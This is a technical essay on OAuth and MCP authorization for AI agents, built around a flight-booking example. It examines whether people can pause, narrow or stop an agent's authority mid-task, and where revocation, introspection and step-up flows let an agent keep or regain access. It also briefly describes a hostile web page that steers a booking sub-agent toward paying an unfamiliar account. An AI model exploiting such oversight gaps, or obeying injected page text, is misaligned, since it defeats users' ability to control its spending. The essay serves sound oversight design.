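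*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), by a co-author of the on-behalf-of-user draft, gives most weight to the rule that a token works at only one server. The rule is meant to stop a malicious server from replaying a token it has received at another server. A hostile flight-search server, for example, can't use its token at the payment server. The payment server also MUST NOT pass the token on, so it needs its own credential to call a card network. This keeps the user's authority from spreading, but the card network receives the payment company's credential instead of the user's, so tracing the charge back to the user depends on the payment company's records.

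Consent is a weaker control than the token check. The page in step 4 names the travel application, which may run several agents, and MCP does not require the page to show the task. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth captures consent only once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. A refresh token can extend that period. The server checks the token at every call, but this confirms only that the token is still valid. If the server checks only the signature and expiry time, as OAuth allows, it will accept a payment that the user no longer wants.

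### Step-up authorization

Suppose the user first approved only `quotes.read`, a scope for checking card fees, and the sub-agent then tries to pay. The server refuses and names the scope it needs:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="payments.create"
```

The client adds this scope to those it requested before, starts a new authorization for the combined set, and retries the payment. MCP's term for this is step-up authorization. A client acting for a user SHOULD attempt it, while one acting on its own behalf may give up instead. An agent can therefore start with little access and gain more only when a call needs it, and each increase can be recorded as a separate event.

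The step-up flow can add scopes but has no way to remove them. The client requests the union of its old and new scopes so that it keeps the access it already has.

Step-up also does not hold an individual payment until someone approves or rejects it. Once the token includes `payments.create`, the 847-dollar fare and a later charge of 1,400 dollars both go through without another prompt. A server may base the required scopes on a call's arguments, so the payment company could require a special scope for charges above 500 dollars. Even then, the new token would cover every later charge above that amount until it expired. Dissanayaka describes step-up as "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller" and leaves the agent's software to check whether the user wants the extra access.

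WorkOS, a company that sells login software, identifies a related gap. The protocol has no standard error that a server can use to request recent proof that a person is present. If a server refused a request because it lacked that proof, and the client treated the refusal as a missing scope, the client would request more permissions for the agent while nobody was watching.

### When the employer decides

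In a large company, the ordinary flow could put dozens of consent pages in front of each employee. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, reports that companies described repeated prompts as one of their biggest difficulties with MCP. The extension of that name, stable since 18 June 2026, moves the decision to the identity provider, the employer's login service. If the Tokyo trip were a business trip, it would work as follows:

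1. The employee logs in to the travel application through the identity provider.
2. The client asks the identity provider for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). The Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* page describes this as a signed statement that this user, through this client, may reach this server.
3. The identity provider applies the administrators' rules, for example on which departments may use the payment server, and then issues the statement or refuses.
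4. The client presents the statement to the payment server's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.

The employee never sees the payment service's consent page. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* presents this as the main benefit of the company's implementation, in which administrators authorize a connection once and employees find it ready when they first open Claude.

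This gives employers more control because administrators can apply one policy to everyone and withdraw an employee's access in one place. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page states that revocation takes effect immediately across all clients. This is true for new tokens, but revoking access at the identity provider does not by itself stop a token already in use, because the provider takes no part in individual tool calls.

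The employee no longer sees the one step in the ordinary flow that shows which application is gaining access to which service. Nobody reviews the flight instead, because the administrators' rules cover only people, applications and servers. Companies have to opt in to the extension, and only some clients support it.

### Requirements for tokens, advice for human approval

MCP covers human approval of tool calls outside its authorization page, and in weaker language. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, while the authorization page says servers "MUST validate that access tokens were issued specifically for them".

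| Rule | Applies to | Page | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the token with every HTTP request | Client | Authorization | MUST |
| Name the target server when requesting a token | Client | Authorization | MUST |
| Reject tokens meant for another server | Server | Authorization | MUST |
| Name the missing scope when refusing a call | Server | Authorization | SHOULD |
| Limit the rate of tool calls | Server | Tools | MUST |
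| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | Tools | SHOULD |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before calling it | Client | Tools | SHOULD |
| Log tool use for audit | Client | Tools | SHOULD |

The overview of the previous Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision contains a stronger sentence, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", which a July draft of the current revision kept. But requirement words in the overview carry their formal meaning only when written in all capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. According to the same overview, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

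Approval happens inside the host, and a tool call has no standard field for reporting it. The payment server therefore receives the same message whether the user studied the fare for a minute or the host approved it automatically. MCP lets a server ask for the user's input before completing a call, through a feature called elicitation, but no rule requires a payment server to use it.

Consent is required in one case. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens for another company's service, and an attacker could exploit a user's earlier approval of one application to gain access through a second. The Model Context Protocol security guidance therefore states that such a server MUST obtain consent separately for each client. This protects the connection, but the calls that follow need no further approval.

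### Why a "destructive" hint is not a permission

A server can attach annotations to its tools, which are short descriptions of how each tool behaves. In March the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed the four behavioural hints:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint` means that its changes may destroy something and do not merely add to it.
- `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe.
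- `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside parties.

A host might skip the approval dialog for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. If a tool has no annotations, the defaults treat it as potentially destructive.

The authorization server grants permissions that restrict what the client can do, whereas annotations only describe a tool and come from the server that offers it. A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete files with it, so clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. The maintainers write that annotations "aren't enforcement", and they think a rule that works only if the annotation is true belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

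Annotations can mislead even when developers write them honestly. A careful developer could reasonably mark a payment tool as non-destructive, because a payment adds a charge and deletes nothing. A host that asked for approval only before destructive calls would then allow the 847-dollar charge without asking. A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. A harmless email search becomes dangerous when the agent also has a tool that can send data to a stranger. The Model Context Protocol project still lists how annotations should relate to human approval as an open question.

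### What the payment server receives

MCP lets the authorization server choose the token's format. If the token follows Bertocci's profile, the payment server can read the user's identity, the calling application, the application's scopes and the expiry time from the token. The call's arguments give the amount, the payee and the card. The client SHOULD also give its software's name and version, but nothing in the call proves they are accurate.

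The payment server doesn't receive the task, so it can't check whether the user asked for a flight to Tokyo or a sofa. It doesn't receive the 1,500-dollar cap either, so it can't detect that a charge of 1,600 dollars exceeds the cap and one of 847 dollars doesn't. If the orchestrator and the sub-agent share the application's client ID, the server can't identify which of them is paying.

Much of this is deliberate. The Model Context Protocol design principles say that servers should not be able to "read the whole conversation" or see into other servers. This is good for privacy, because a flight-search company shouldn't be reading the user's email. But it also means that only the host can see both the cap and the payment.

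Earlier calls are hidden for a similar reason. The payment server doesn't receive the flight searches, which went to another server. It can look up its own past charges to the user, but since the July revision removed sessions from MCP, the protocol doesn't link those charges to one task. Two payments of $847 might be a duplicate charge or tickets for two travellers. A server can return a reference, such as a basket number, for the model to include in later calls, but this works only for calls to that server and depends on the model including the reference.

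### Verdicts on the five controls

| Control | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Assemblable | A server that checks each token with its authorization server could refuse a suspended token and accept it again later. The client would receive the same 401 as for an expired token. Cancelling work in progress, which MCP also supports, leaves the token valid. |
| Scoped demotion | Assemblable | The same check could return a shorter list of scopes during the task. |
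| Delegation limit | Content assemblable; depth and total use absent | OAuth's token exchange could give a sub-agent a narrower token. MCP has no field for the number of steps or for a shared budget. |
| Human escalation | Advised | Applications SHOULD let a person deny calls, but MCP does not require a server to wait for that person. |
| Audit binding | Absent | Clients SHOULD log tool use, but the log has no verifiable link to a human decision. |

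Demotion would also conflict with step-up authorization. If the user withdrew `payments.create`, the server would refuse the next payment for lack of scope, and a client following MCP's advice would request the scope again. An authorization server that granted the request without showing the user a page would undo the demotion within seconds.

Part of this may change. In August the maintainers wrote in the Model Context Protocol roadmap that authorization today is "built around a person approving access in a browser". They plan to support agents that have their own identity and delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. The protocol's authorization group is also responsible for per-tool scopes and Rich Authorization Requests, and these could carry a spending cap to the payment server. The roadmap's authorization work does not include a way to suspend a grant.

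## Can a person pause an agent and later let it resume?

To pause an agent, a person has to change what happens to a token that is already in use. Suppose the booking sub-agent received a 60-minute access token at 10:00, and the user decides at 10:10 to put the Tokyo trip on hold. The user controls neither the sub-agent, which holds the token, nor the payment service, which accepts it. Existing standards offer several ways for the decision to take effect, but their designers were thinking mostly of logouts and stolen credentials, and the standards are much better at ending an agent's authority than at restoring it.

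### Expiry, revocation and introspection

If nobody sends a message, the user's decision at 10:10 has no effect until the token expires at 11:00, when the authorization server can decline to issue another.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines revocation as a message from the client to the authorization server, mainly for cleanup. When a user logs out of an application or uninstalls it, the application notifies the server that it no longer needs its token. The server refuses the request if the token belongs to a different client, so an overseer can't send this message directly. The travel application could send it when the user presses a stop button, which works as long as the application behaves properly. The user may also be able to withdraw the grant at the authorization server, perhaps on a settings page, but the standard defines no message for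 that.

Revocation is final, and its effect depends on which token the client names. Authorization servers MUST support revoking refresh tokens but only SHOULD support revoking access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both SHOULD also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant. When a client revokes only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can then use it to get a new access token within seconds.

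Even a thorough revocation changes only the authorization server's records, and a payment service that validates tokens offline does not check those records. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggested using either short-lived access tokens or some "currently non-standardized" exchange between the authorization server and the service that receives the token.

Two years later, *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized such an exchange. The resource server sends the token to the authorization server, which replies with an `active` field set to true or false. If the value is false, the payment service refuses the call. The standard lets each authorization server define what counts as active, which makes a pause possible. The server could return false from 10:10 until the user lifts the pause, then true again.

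Such a pause would have to cover the grant as well as the token. Authorization servers SHOULD NOT reveal why a token is inactive, so the payment service can't distinguish a paused token from an expired one and refuses both in the same way. The agent's software then presents its refresh token to request a new access token, as it normally does when one expires. If the authorization server issued one, the pause would end almost at once.

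To pause an agent, the authorization server has to refuse its refresh token for now and accept it later, but OAuth has no error code for a temporary refusal. The closest one, `invalid_grant`, means the refresh token is invalid, expired or revoked, so a client may reasonably delete it. After a two-hour pause, a 60-minute access token will have expired, so resuming would depend on a refresh token the client may no longer have.

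### A stop signal from another company

With introspection, the payment service receives information only when it requests it. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one company notify another without waiting for a request. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, call the sender a transmitter and the recipient a receiver.

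This could help with the business-trip version of the booking, in which the employer's identity provider approves the connection but takes no part in the tool calls. The identity provider would be the transmitter and the payment service the receiver:

1. The payment service sets up a stream of events with the identity provider and chooses how to receive them. The identity provider can push each event to an address that the payment service supplies, or the payment service can collect events by polling.
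2. At 10:10 the employee or a manager stops the agent at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider signs an event and delivers it.
4. The payment service checks the signature, finds the sessions that match the event and ends them.

The event would be `session-revoked`, as Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define it in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (2025), a companion specification known as CAEP. With plain names again in place of web addresses, it might contain:

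```
{
  "iss": "employer-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "jti": "e7720c",
  "iat": 1796465402,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "employer-login",
      "sub": "employee-307"
    },
    "application": { "format": "opaque", "id": "booking-agent" }
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "user",
      "event_timestamp": 1796465400
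    }
  }
}
```

The `sub_id` field identifies which sessions have ended, here any that belong to both this employee and this agent. The event timestamp is 10:10, and the identity provider issued the event two seconds later.

The framework doesn't guarantee step 4, because it lets each deployment decide whether the receiver must enforce an event or can treat it as information only (Tulshibagwale et al.). The AIMS draft is stricter and requires a service that has received a revocation to enforce it "without undue delay" and to stop using cached decisions (Kasselman et al.). But the draft also makes subscribing to such events optional, so a payment service can avoid this duty by not subscribing.

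Identifying the agent is another difficulty. The sample event would stop the booking agent and leave the employee's own login alone, but not every product will support it. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, July 2026) requires compatible products to support only an email address or an account identifier from a particular issuer for naming the subject of a revocation. An event that used either one to name the employee would also end the employee's own sessions at the payment service. A product can also conform without handling `session-revoked`, because the profile requires only one of three use cases.

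None of CAEP's eight event types pauses or resumes a session. A related specification, *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. It defines an `account-disabled` event and a matching `account-enabled` event for when the account returns to use. An employer that gave every agent its own account could use these events to build a pause control. But if an agent works under a person's account, disabling it would lock that person out too.

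### How many calls get through

After someone stops an agent, the number of calls it can still make is its call rate multiplied by the delay before the payment service starts refusing them. If the payment service checks the token offline, the delay is the time left until the token expires. For example, if an agent makes 20 calls a minute and someone stops it 10 minutes into a 60-minute token, it can still make 20 × (60 − 10) = 1,000 calls. If the payment service uses introspection and caches each answer for one minute, the agent can make at most about 20.

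| How the payment service learns of the stop | Longest delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of the 60-minute token | 50 minutes | 1,000 |
| Expiry, if tokens last 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Introspection, with answers cached for a minute | 1 minute | 20 |
| Shared Signals, with events collected every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Introspection at every call | None | 0 |

These figures hold only if the authorization server issues no new tokens after the stop and services act on events as soon as they receive them. They exclude calls the service had already accepted. The Shared Signals figure also depends on how quickly the transmitter produces the event. In one of the sample events from Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, the timestamps are 168 seconds apart, which would let through another 56 calls. That is only sample data, but a late event would let the agent keep making calls,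 just as a late expiry would.

Most of the 1,000 calls might be harmless fare searches, but if one in a hundred were a payment, the agent could still make ten payments after the user told it to stop.

Caching reduces the number of introspection queries but can delay a pause from taking effect. For an agent making 20 calls a minute, checking every call means 1,200 queries an hour to the authorization server, while a one-minute cache cuts this to 60. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services turn caching off. A payment service could reasonably make a fresh query for every charge but accept a cached answer for requests that only read data.

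### Can short lifetimes replace revocation?

Kasselman and colleagues hold that short-lived credentials can replace explicit revocation, and there are good reasons for this view. Expiry still works when a stop signal is lost, and it ends the use of a stolen token even if nobody has noticed the theft. It also has an advantage over revocation for pausing an agent, because an issuer that has stopped renewing a credential can start again without asking the user for a new grant.

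The delay is acceptable only if token lifetimes are very short. The interoperability profile by Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber defines a short-lived token as one that lasts no more than 60 minutes. That definition covers the tokens receivers use to manage their event streams, but a payment token with the same lifetime would allow the 1,000 further calls. To match introspection with a one-minute cache, access tokens would have to last one minute. The authorization server would then issue each agent 60 tokens an hour for each service, instead of one. Looker mentions this burden on issuers as a drawback of short-lived tokens, but cached introspection generates about as many requests, so the load is not a decisive objection.

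A more serious problem is that an agent holds two kinds of credential. The AIMS draft's argument is about the identity credential, which the agent uses to obtain access tokens. Suppose both last 60 minutes, and the issuer stops renewing the identity credential just after issuing one. At the end of the hour, the agent can still use that credential to obtain a new access token, which works for another hour. The pause then takes effect only after nearly 120 minutes, or 2,400 calls. The authorization server can prevent this by refusing to issue new access tokens, or by making each one unusable without a current identity credential, but someone has to arrange that in advance.

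Somebody also has to tell the issuer to stop renewing. The draft lets issuers consider various kinds of evidence at each renewal, including "operator assertions", and a statement that an agent is paused could be one of these. Companies can therefore build a pause under AIMS, but the draft gives no format for the statement, so each would have to invent its own. Short lifetimes limit the damage when a stop fails, but an overseer who wants the payment service to refuse the next call still needs introspection or a signal.

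### What a pause needs beyond a stop

The user in the Tokyo example expects the booking to continue two hours later, so the pause must preserve the task along with the authority. By 10:10 the sub-agent has compared fares, chosen an airline and perhaps filled in the passenger details. If the user can only kill the program, this work is lost, even if the authorization server keeps the grant. But saved work goes out of date. The 847-dollar fare may cost 1,100 dollars by noon, which is still under the cap, and a sub-agent that picked up where it left off would try to buy a fare that no longer exists. When it resumes, the agent should check prices again before paying.

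A pause also needs a rule for calls already in progress. The payment service might accept the charge one second before the pause arrives and forward it to the card network. It could then let the charge finish, try to cancel it, or refund it afterwards. The standards for revocation, introspection and session events don't specify which. The choice matters when the agent resumes, because a sub-agent that never received a reply may assume the payment failed and pay again. The safest rule is probably for the service to finish the calls it has already accepted, refuse any that arrive during the pause, and report the outcome when the agent resumes.

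A pause must also reach the sub-agents. If the user pauses the orchestrator while the booking sub-agent holds its own token, the payment can still go through. If one authorization server issued both tokens, it could link them to the same grant and suspend them together. Across companies, the server would need a way to pass the pause on, and revoking delegated tokens has the same problem.

Finally, someone other than the agent must decide when the pause ends. An MCP client that receives a 401 refusal may start a new authorization. If the authorization server remembers the user's earlier approval and skips the consent page, the agent obtains a new grant and the pause ends without anyone lifting it. The authorization server also needs to record who imposed the pause and who may lift it, because a manager who has stopped an agent on suspicion of fraud won't want the employee to restart it. A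 CAEP event can indicate that a user or a policy caused a change, but it has no dedicated field for naming the person responsible.

### The "suspended" status

Token Status List, the draft with the SUSPENDED value, gives each token a numbered entry in a list. The authorization server signs and publishes the list, and updates a token's entry when its status changes. The payment service downloads the list and looks up the token's entry. Looker designed this so that a service could check many tokens with few requests. It also protects privacy, because the authorization server doesn't learn which token the service is checking.

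An entry can be one, two, four or eight bits long. SUSPENDED has the value 2, which doesn't fit into a single bit, so an authorization server with one-bit entries can revoke tokens but not suspend them. Using two bits adds little storage. Before compression, a list of a million tokens takes up 250,000 bytes at two bits each, compared with 125,000 at one bit.

The specification applies to access tokens, which Looker gives as an example of its use. The token must be a signed structure with a `status` claim that points to the list, which rules out the opaque strings that some authorization servers issue. Bertocci's token format can carry this claim but does not require it. A payment service that performs only Bertocci's checks would accept a suspended token without downloading the list.

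Caching can also keep a suspension from taking effect. The draft's sample list lets a service keep its copy for 43,200 seconds (12 hours). A payment service that downloaded the list at 9:00 could keep using that copy until 21:00, long after the 60-minute token had expired, so the agent could make the same 1,000 calls as with no list. An issuer that wants suspension to work quickly has to set a much shorter caching period. It also has to stop issuing new tokens from the grant, since each entry covers only one token.

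In November 2026 Looker's draft specification was with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication, and was due to become a Proposed Standard. It will give companies a common way to publish that a token is suspended, but it won't give the overseer a way to request the suspension, and it won't stop the client from asking for another token. A pause built on it is therefore assemblable, like one built on introspection.

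### Cancelling and waiting in MCP and A2A

MCP and A2A can both manage long-running tasks, which seem like a natural place to support pausing. MCP introduced tasks in November 2025 with states for working, waiting for input, completed, failed and cancelled. Version 1.0 of A2A has similar states, plus one for an agent waiting for authorization.

Cancellation is final in both protocols, so if the user cancels the booking at 10:10 and the meeting date is confirmed at 12:10, the travel application has to start a new task. The waiting states keep a task alive, but the agent doing the work enters them when it needs something, such as a passport number. Neither protocol has a request that lets an overseer move a running task into a waiting state and later release it. Pause is therefore absent from the task features, although one can be built using the authorization side of MCP.

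Cancelling a task also leaves the token valid, so a booking sub-agent at another company that ignores an A2A cancellation can still pay.

### Finer actions than on and off

Some engineers at the IETF have begun to describe this gap. Wu (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, an individual draft from July, argues that operators mostly stop agents with tools that were never meant for the purpose, such as killing a process, revoking an API key or blocking network traffic. The draft calls current intervention "largely binary", since "either the agent runs or it does not", and lists six actions that operators ought to have. In the Tokyo booking they might look like this:

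| Action | Possible use in the booking |
|---|---|
| Soft redirect | Tell the agent to look at Wednesday flights too |
| Scope restriction | Let it search but not pay |
| Checkpoint | Save the fares it has found |
| Task suspension | Hold the booking until the meeting date is certain |
| Rollback | Cancel a ticket it has just bought |
| Hard termination | End the task for good |

LangGraph, a software framework for building agents, can pause a task, wait for a person's answer and continue. An administrator can also suspend a service account and later undo the suspension. The draft mentions both tools, so "largely binary" is a little too strong as a general claim, though it fairly describes what an outsider can do to an agent. The draft better supports the complaint that stopping an agent from outside doesn't reliably save its work. Wu finds that killing a process, cancelling a task and revoking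 access all fail to preserve the agent's state in a form that allows recovery, but bases this on a survey of a few frameworks and reports no tests.

The proposal covers only network-management agents, such as those a telecoms company might use to find and repair faults. Such an operator often controls the equipment its agents work on and employs staff to watch them, while a traveller with a booking agent does neither. Wu also leaves the choice of protocol until people have agreed on requirements, so the draft contains no suspend message that a payment service could adopt. Wu does propose work on a protocol for human intervention, which would be useful well beyond telecoms if anyone extended it.

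### Does pausing belong to the agent's runtime?

Richard Barnes objected in Vienna that pausing looks like a problem for applications, and the objection has some force. The runtime, the software that runs the agent's loop of model queries and tool calls, tracks which step the agent has reached, so it can let a payment finish, save the fares and then stop making calls. Pausing there needs no new token format and can take effect before the next call. A company that runs its own agents on its own systems should probably build its pause button in the runtime.

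The case is much weaker when the runtime belongs to someone else. Wu points out that developers write LangGraph's pause into their own code, and nobody outside the framework can reach it through a standard interface. If another company runs the booking sub-agent, the user can pause it only if that company has chosen to offer a pause control. The user also has trouble confirming that the pause worked. According to Wu, OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, has no way to mark a step as suspended and awaiting approval. And if an attacker has taken over the runtime, the user would be sending the pause request to software the attacker controls.

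The payment service can better enforce a pause against an uncooperative runtime, because it can refuse the call whatever the agent does. But refusing calls can disrupt an agent that is working normally. A sub-agent that gets a 401 every three seconds may keep retrying, tell the user that the booking failed, or try another payment tool for which it holds a different token. The runtime needs a signal that the refusal is temporary so that it can save the task and wait.

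A dependable pause across companies therefore needs the authorization server to suspend the grant and the runtime to save the work. Companies can build both today, but they lack a common message that identifies the grant, marks the suspension as temporary and specifies who may lift it. Without one, a travel company and a booking company that want to offer customers a pause button have to agree on the details privately, and again with every payment service their agents use.

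## Can part of an agent's authority be removed during a task?

While comparing fares to Tokyo, the booking sub-agent reads a page with instructions for travellers to send a 200-dollar deposit to an unfamiliar account. The user notices this in the agent's activity log at 10:10. A pause would stop the whole booking, and the search is still useful, so the user wants to remove the sub-agent's authority to pay but let it keep looking for flights.

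If search and payment have separate grants, the user can revoke the payment grant without affecting the search. MCP makes this easier because each token works at only one server. But revocation is final, so the user would have to consent again before the sub-agent could buy the ticket. A single travel service may also offer both tools behind one token with two scopes, `fares.read` and `payments.create`. Revoking that token ends the search too, so the user needs a way to remove only `payments.create`.

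### Asking for less at the next refresh

The sub-agent's software could use its refresh token to request `fares.read` alone. But only the client can make that request, and a sub-agent deceived by the message has no reason to make it.

The reduction may not last either. If a later refresh request leaves out the scope field, OAuth 2.0 treats it as a request for everything the user originally granted. A client that gave up permission to make payments at 10:10 could get it back at the next renewal without asking for it. Engineers discussed this in *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior* (2024), a thread on the OAuth group's mailing list. Sachin Mamoru pointed out that Curity, which sells login software, carries the reduction over to later tokens. Another participant replied that the specification is clear, whatever one vendor does. To predict whether the reduction will last,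 an overseer would have to know which product the travel service uses.

The authorization server is in a better position to narrow the agent's access. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026), an individual draft from July, states that authorization servers MAY narrow a refresh token's scope at any time in response to policy changes or security events. A travel service could put a switch for this on its settings page. With introspection, the change would take effect at the next call. Companies could therefore build demotion from existing parts, but each would have to design its own switch, and an employer or supervisor would have no standard message for operating it.

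### Finer permissions, fixed at issue

A scope is either present or absent. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, defined a parameter called `authorization_details` that can carry something more precise. For the booking, with field names made up for the example, it might contain:

```
"authorization_details": [
  { "type": "flight_search", "actions": ["search"] },
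  { "type": "flight_payment", "actions": ["pay"],
    "payee": "airline", "max_amount": "1500" }
]
```

A travel service that enforced these limits would refuse the 200-dollar deposit because the payee isn't the airline. That improves on `payments.create`. The user might still want to stop payments, since a page that can suggest a deposit can also steer the sub-agent towards a 1,400-dollar fare on the right airline.

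The format helps less here because the authorization server fixes the limits when it issues the token. Lowering `max_amount` to 900 at 10:10, or deleting the second entry, requires a new token and some way to stop the old one from working. Detailed permissions can specify a demotion more exactly than scopes can, but they don't provide a way to carry it out.

### Replacing the grant

The OpenID Foundation has worked on changing the grant itself. Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov (2023), in *Grant Management for OAuth 2.0 (Draft)*, observe that the grant is fundamental to OAuth but has no explicit representation in the protocol. Their draft gives each grant an identifier, `grant_id`, and lets a client query, extend, replace or revoke it. Replacing the grant would remove the power to pay as follows:

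1. The travel application, as the client, sends the user's browser to the authorization server with the `grant_id`, the action `replace` and the full list of permissions it wants to keep, here only `fares.read`.
2. The user logs in and approves the shorter list.
3. The server reduces the grant to that list and invalidates the old refresh tokens. The identifier stays the same.
4. The application collects new tokens and the search continues.

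This comes closest to a standard way to demote an agent, but it puts the wrong party in charge, because only the client can start the process. The client must also be confidential, meaning it can keep a credential secret, which generally rules out an agent application installed on a laptop. The user takes part only by approving what the client proposes, so a user who wants to remove a power has to wait for the application to propose it. The record of a grant can show who last updated it, but the only permitted values are `client` and `authorization_server`, so it can't identify an employer or supervisor.

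Replacing the grant doesn't change self-contained access tokens already in use, so Lodderstedt and colleagues tell servers that need the change to take effect immediately to revoke those tokens by some other means. The server also has to know which part of a grant to change, which is simple for a named scope but harder for an entry in `authorization_details`. The draft suggests that each ecosystem either give the entries identifiers or define its own way of comparing them.

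Banks already use this idea. SIX's *Grant Management* documentation for bLink, the Swiss company's platform, requires every service provider to support both replacing and merging. Merging only adds permissions. A provider MUST NOT remove a scope because a merge request omits it, so removing one requires a full replacement. The working group had called the additive action "update" until someone noted in the OpenID Foundation's *Change grant_management_action "update" to "add" or "append"* that an update apparently couldn't remove privileges.

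The Grant Management draft has not become a final specification, and work on it seems to have stopped. OpenID Foundation members approved a first Implementer's Draft, a stable version for early adopters, by 66 votes to 2, according to *Implementer's Draft of FAPI Grant Management Approved* (2021). Version 3 followed in May 2023.

### Events that report a change

CAEP events, such as the one that reports a revoked session, don't depend on the client. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define two other event types that are relevant to removing part of an agent's authority.

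A `token-claims-change` event reports that a claim in a token has a new value. In one of their examples a user's role becomes `ro-admin`, presumably a read-only administrator, which would be a demotion. The examples involve tokens and assertions about a user's identity, but the definition covers any claim in a token, so an authorization server could try the same with a scope. Leaving out the routine fields and shortening the names, the event for the booking might be:

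```
"sub_id": {
  "format": "jwt_id",
  "iss": "travel-login",
  "jti": "c41d77"
},
"events": {
  "token-claims-change": {
    "initiating_entity": "user",
    "event_timestamp": 1796465400,
    "claims": { "scope": "fares.read" }
  }
}
```

This identifies the token and the authority that remains, which is most of what the user wants to express. But it applies only to the token `c41d77`. The next access token will have a different identifier, so the authorization server must also narrow the grant.

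A `risk-level-change` event is much less exact. It reports that the risk for a user, device, session or other subject is now LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, and it may give a reason. The travel application could use HIGH to warn other companies about the suspicious message, but it couldn't use the event to tell them to stop payments and allow searches. One service might block the agent completely while another only recorded the warning.

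Neither definition requires the receiver to reduce access, because the underlying format was designed for statements of fact. *Security Event Token (SET)* (Hunt, Jones and colleagues, 2018), which defines that format, states that "Security events are not commands issued between parties" and that a recipient takes its own independent action, "if any". This is sensible for a general alert system, because the sender may not know what relationship the recipient has with the user, or whether it has one. For an overseer, it means that a payment service can receive and understand the event above and still accept the next charge.

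Support for the two events is also uneven. The interoperability profile by Tulshibagwale and colleagues covers logouts, credential changes and device compliance, so a product can conform without handling either event. Some vendors go beyond the profile. SailPoint's *Shared Signal Framework Receiver* announcement reports that the company's identity software now accepts both events and matches them to a user.

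### The duty in the AIMS draft

The AIMS draft fills part of this gap by putting duties on whoever receives a signal. Kasselman and colleagues write that the recipient SHOULD respond by attenuating access, which it can do by ending local sessions, discarding cached tokens, obtaining new tokens with updated constraints, reducing privileges, or running the policy check again. Recipients MUST enforce revoked or downgraded authorization "without undue delay", and deployments must log the remediation and its cause.

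This is stronger than anything in CAEP, and it explicitly allows for authority to be reduced without being removed entirely. But the recipient of a risk signal chooses how to respond. After a HIGH risk signal, the travel service could end the session, which would also stop the search. It could also rerun its policy check, find no rule about suspicious messages, and keep accepting payments. The duty to enforce a downgrade applies only after someone has downgraded the authorization, and the draft defines no message for downgrading it. Scoped demotion is therefore a recommendation in the AIMS draft, not a requirement, even though part of the text uses the word MUST.

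### Which powers, until when, and who restores them

None of the routes can carry a complete instruction for the booking, which would remove `payments.create`, keep `fares.read`, and leave both settings in place until the user has investigated the message and personally restored payment.

| Route | Who starts it | Which powers go | Until when | Who restores them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower refresh request | Client | Scopes the client leaves out | The client's next broader request | Client |
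| Replaced grant | Client, with the user's consent | Everything outside the new list | Not stated | Client, with the user's consent |
| Claims-change event | Sender of the event | Whatever the new values exclude | Not stated | Not stated |
| Risk-change event | Sender of the event | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AIMS remediation | Recipient of a signal | Recipient decides | Not stated | Not stated |

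A demotion with no end point lasts until somebody remembers to lift it. The sub-agent may be unable to pay for next month's trip, with nobody remembering why. The CAEP events have no field for duration, and Hunt and colleagues advise against putting an expiry time on an event because it records something that has already happened.

Who restores a removed permission matters more for safety, because a client that follows MCP's step-up advice will request `payments.create` again. That request looks the same whether the user never granted the scope or removed it ten minutes ago, so the authorization server needs its own record of which scopes the user removed.

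Specifying which power to remove is also hard, because the user cares about an effect (spending money) while a scope covers particular operations. In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent can often reach the same goal by different paths that need different permissions. If `fares.read` also covers holding a seat for a non-refundable fee, the sub-agent can still spend money after losing `payments.create`. They recommend judging a control by the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as by what the agent did. By that measure, a pause is sometimes better than removing one permission, because a sub-agent influenced by a hostile page can do harm with search alone, for instance by putting a passport number into a query.

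### Gaining authority is easier than losing it

The standards offer more help when an agent lacks a permission. MCP's step-up procedure identifies the scope the client should request. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), a June draft, would do something similar for detailed permissions, with a standard error for insufficient `authorization_details` and structured guidance on how to fix it.

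Parecki's draft would let the client skip the failed call. In its example, a user approves access to a profile and permission to read and make payments. The authorization server first issues an access token for the profile alone and a refresh token that covers everything the user approved. A new field, `refresh_token_scope`, lists what the client can obtain later. When the client needs to make a payment, it uses the refresh token to get a payment token without sending the user to another consent page.

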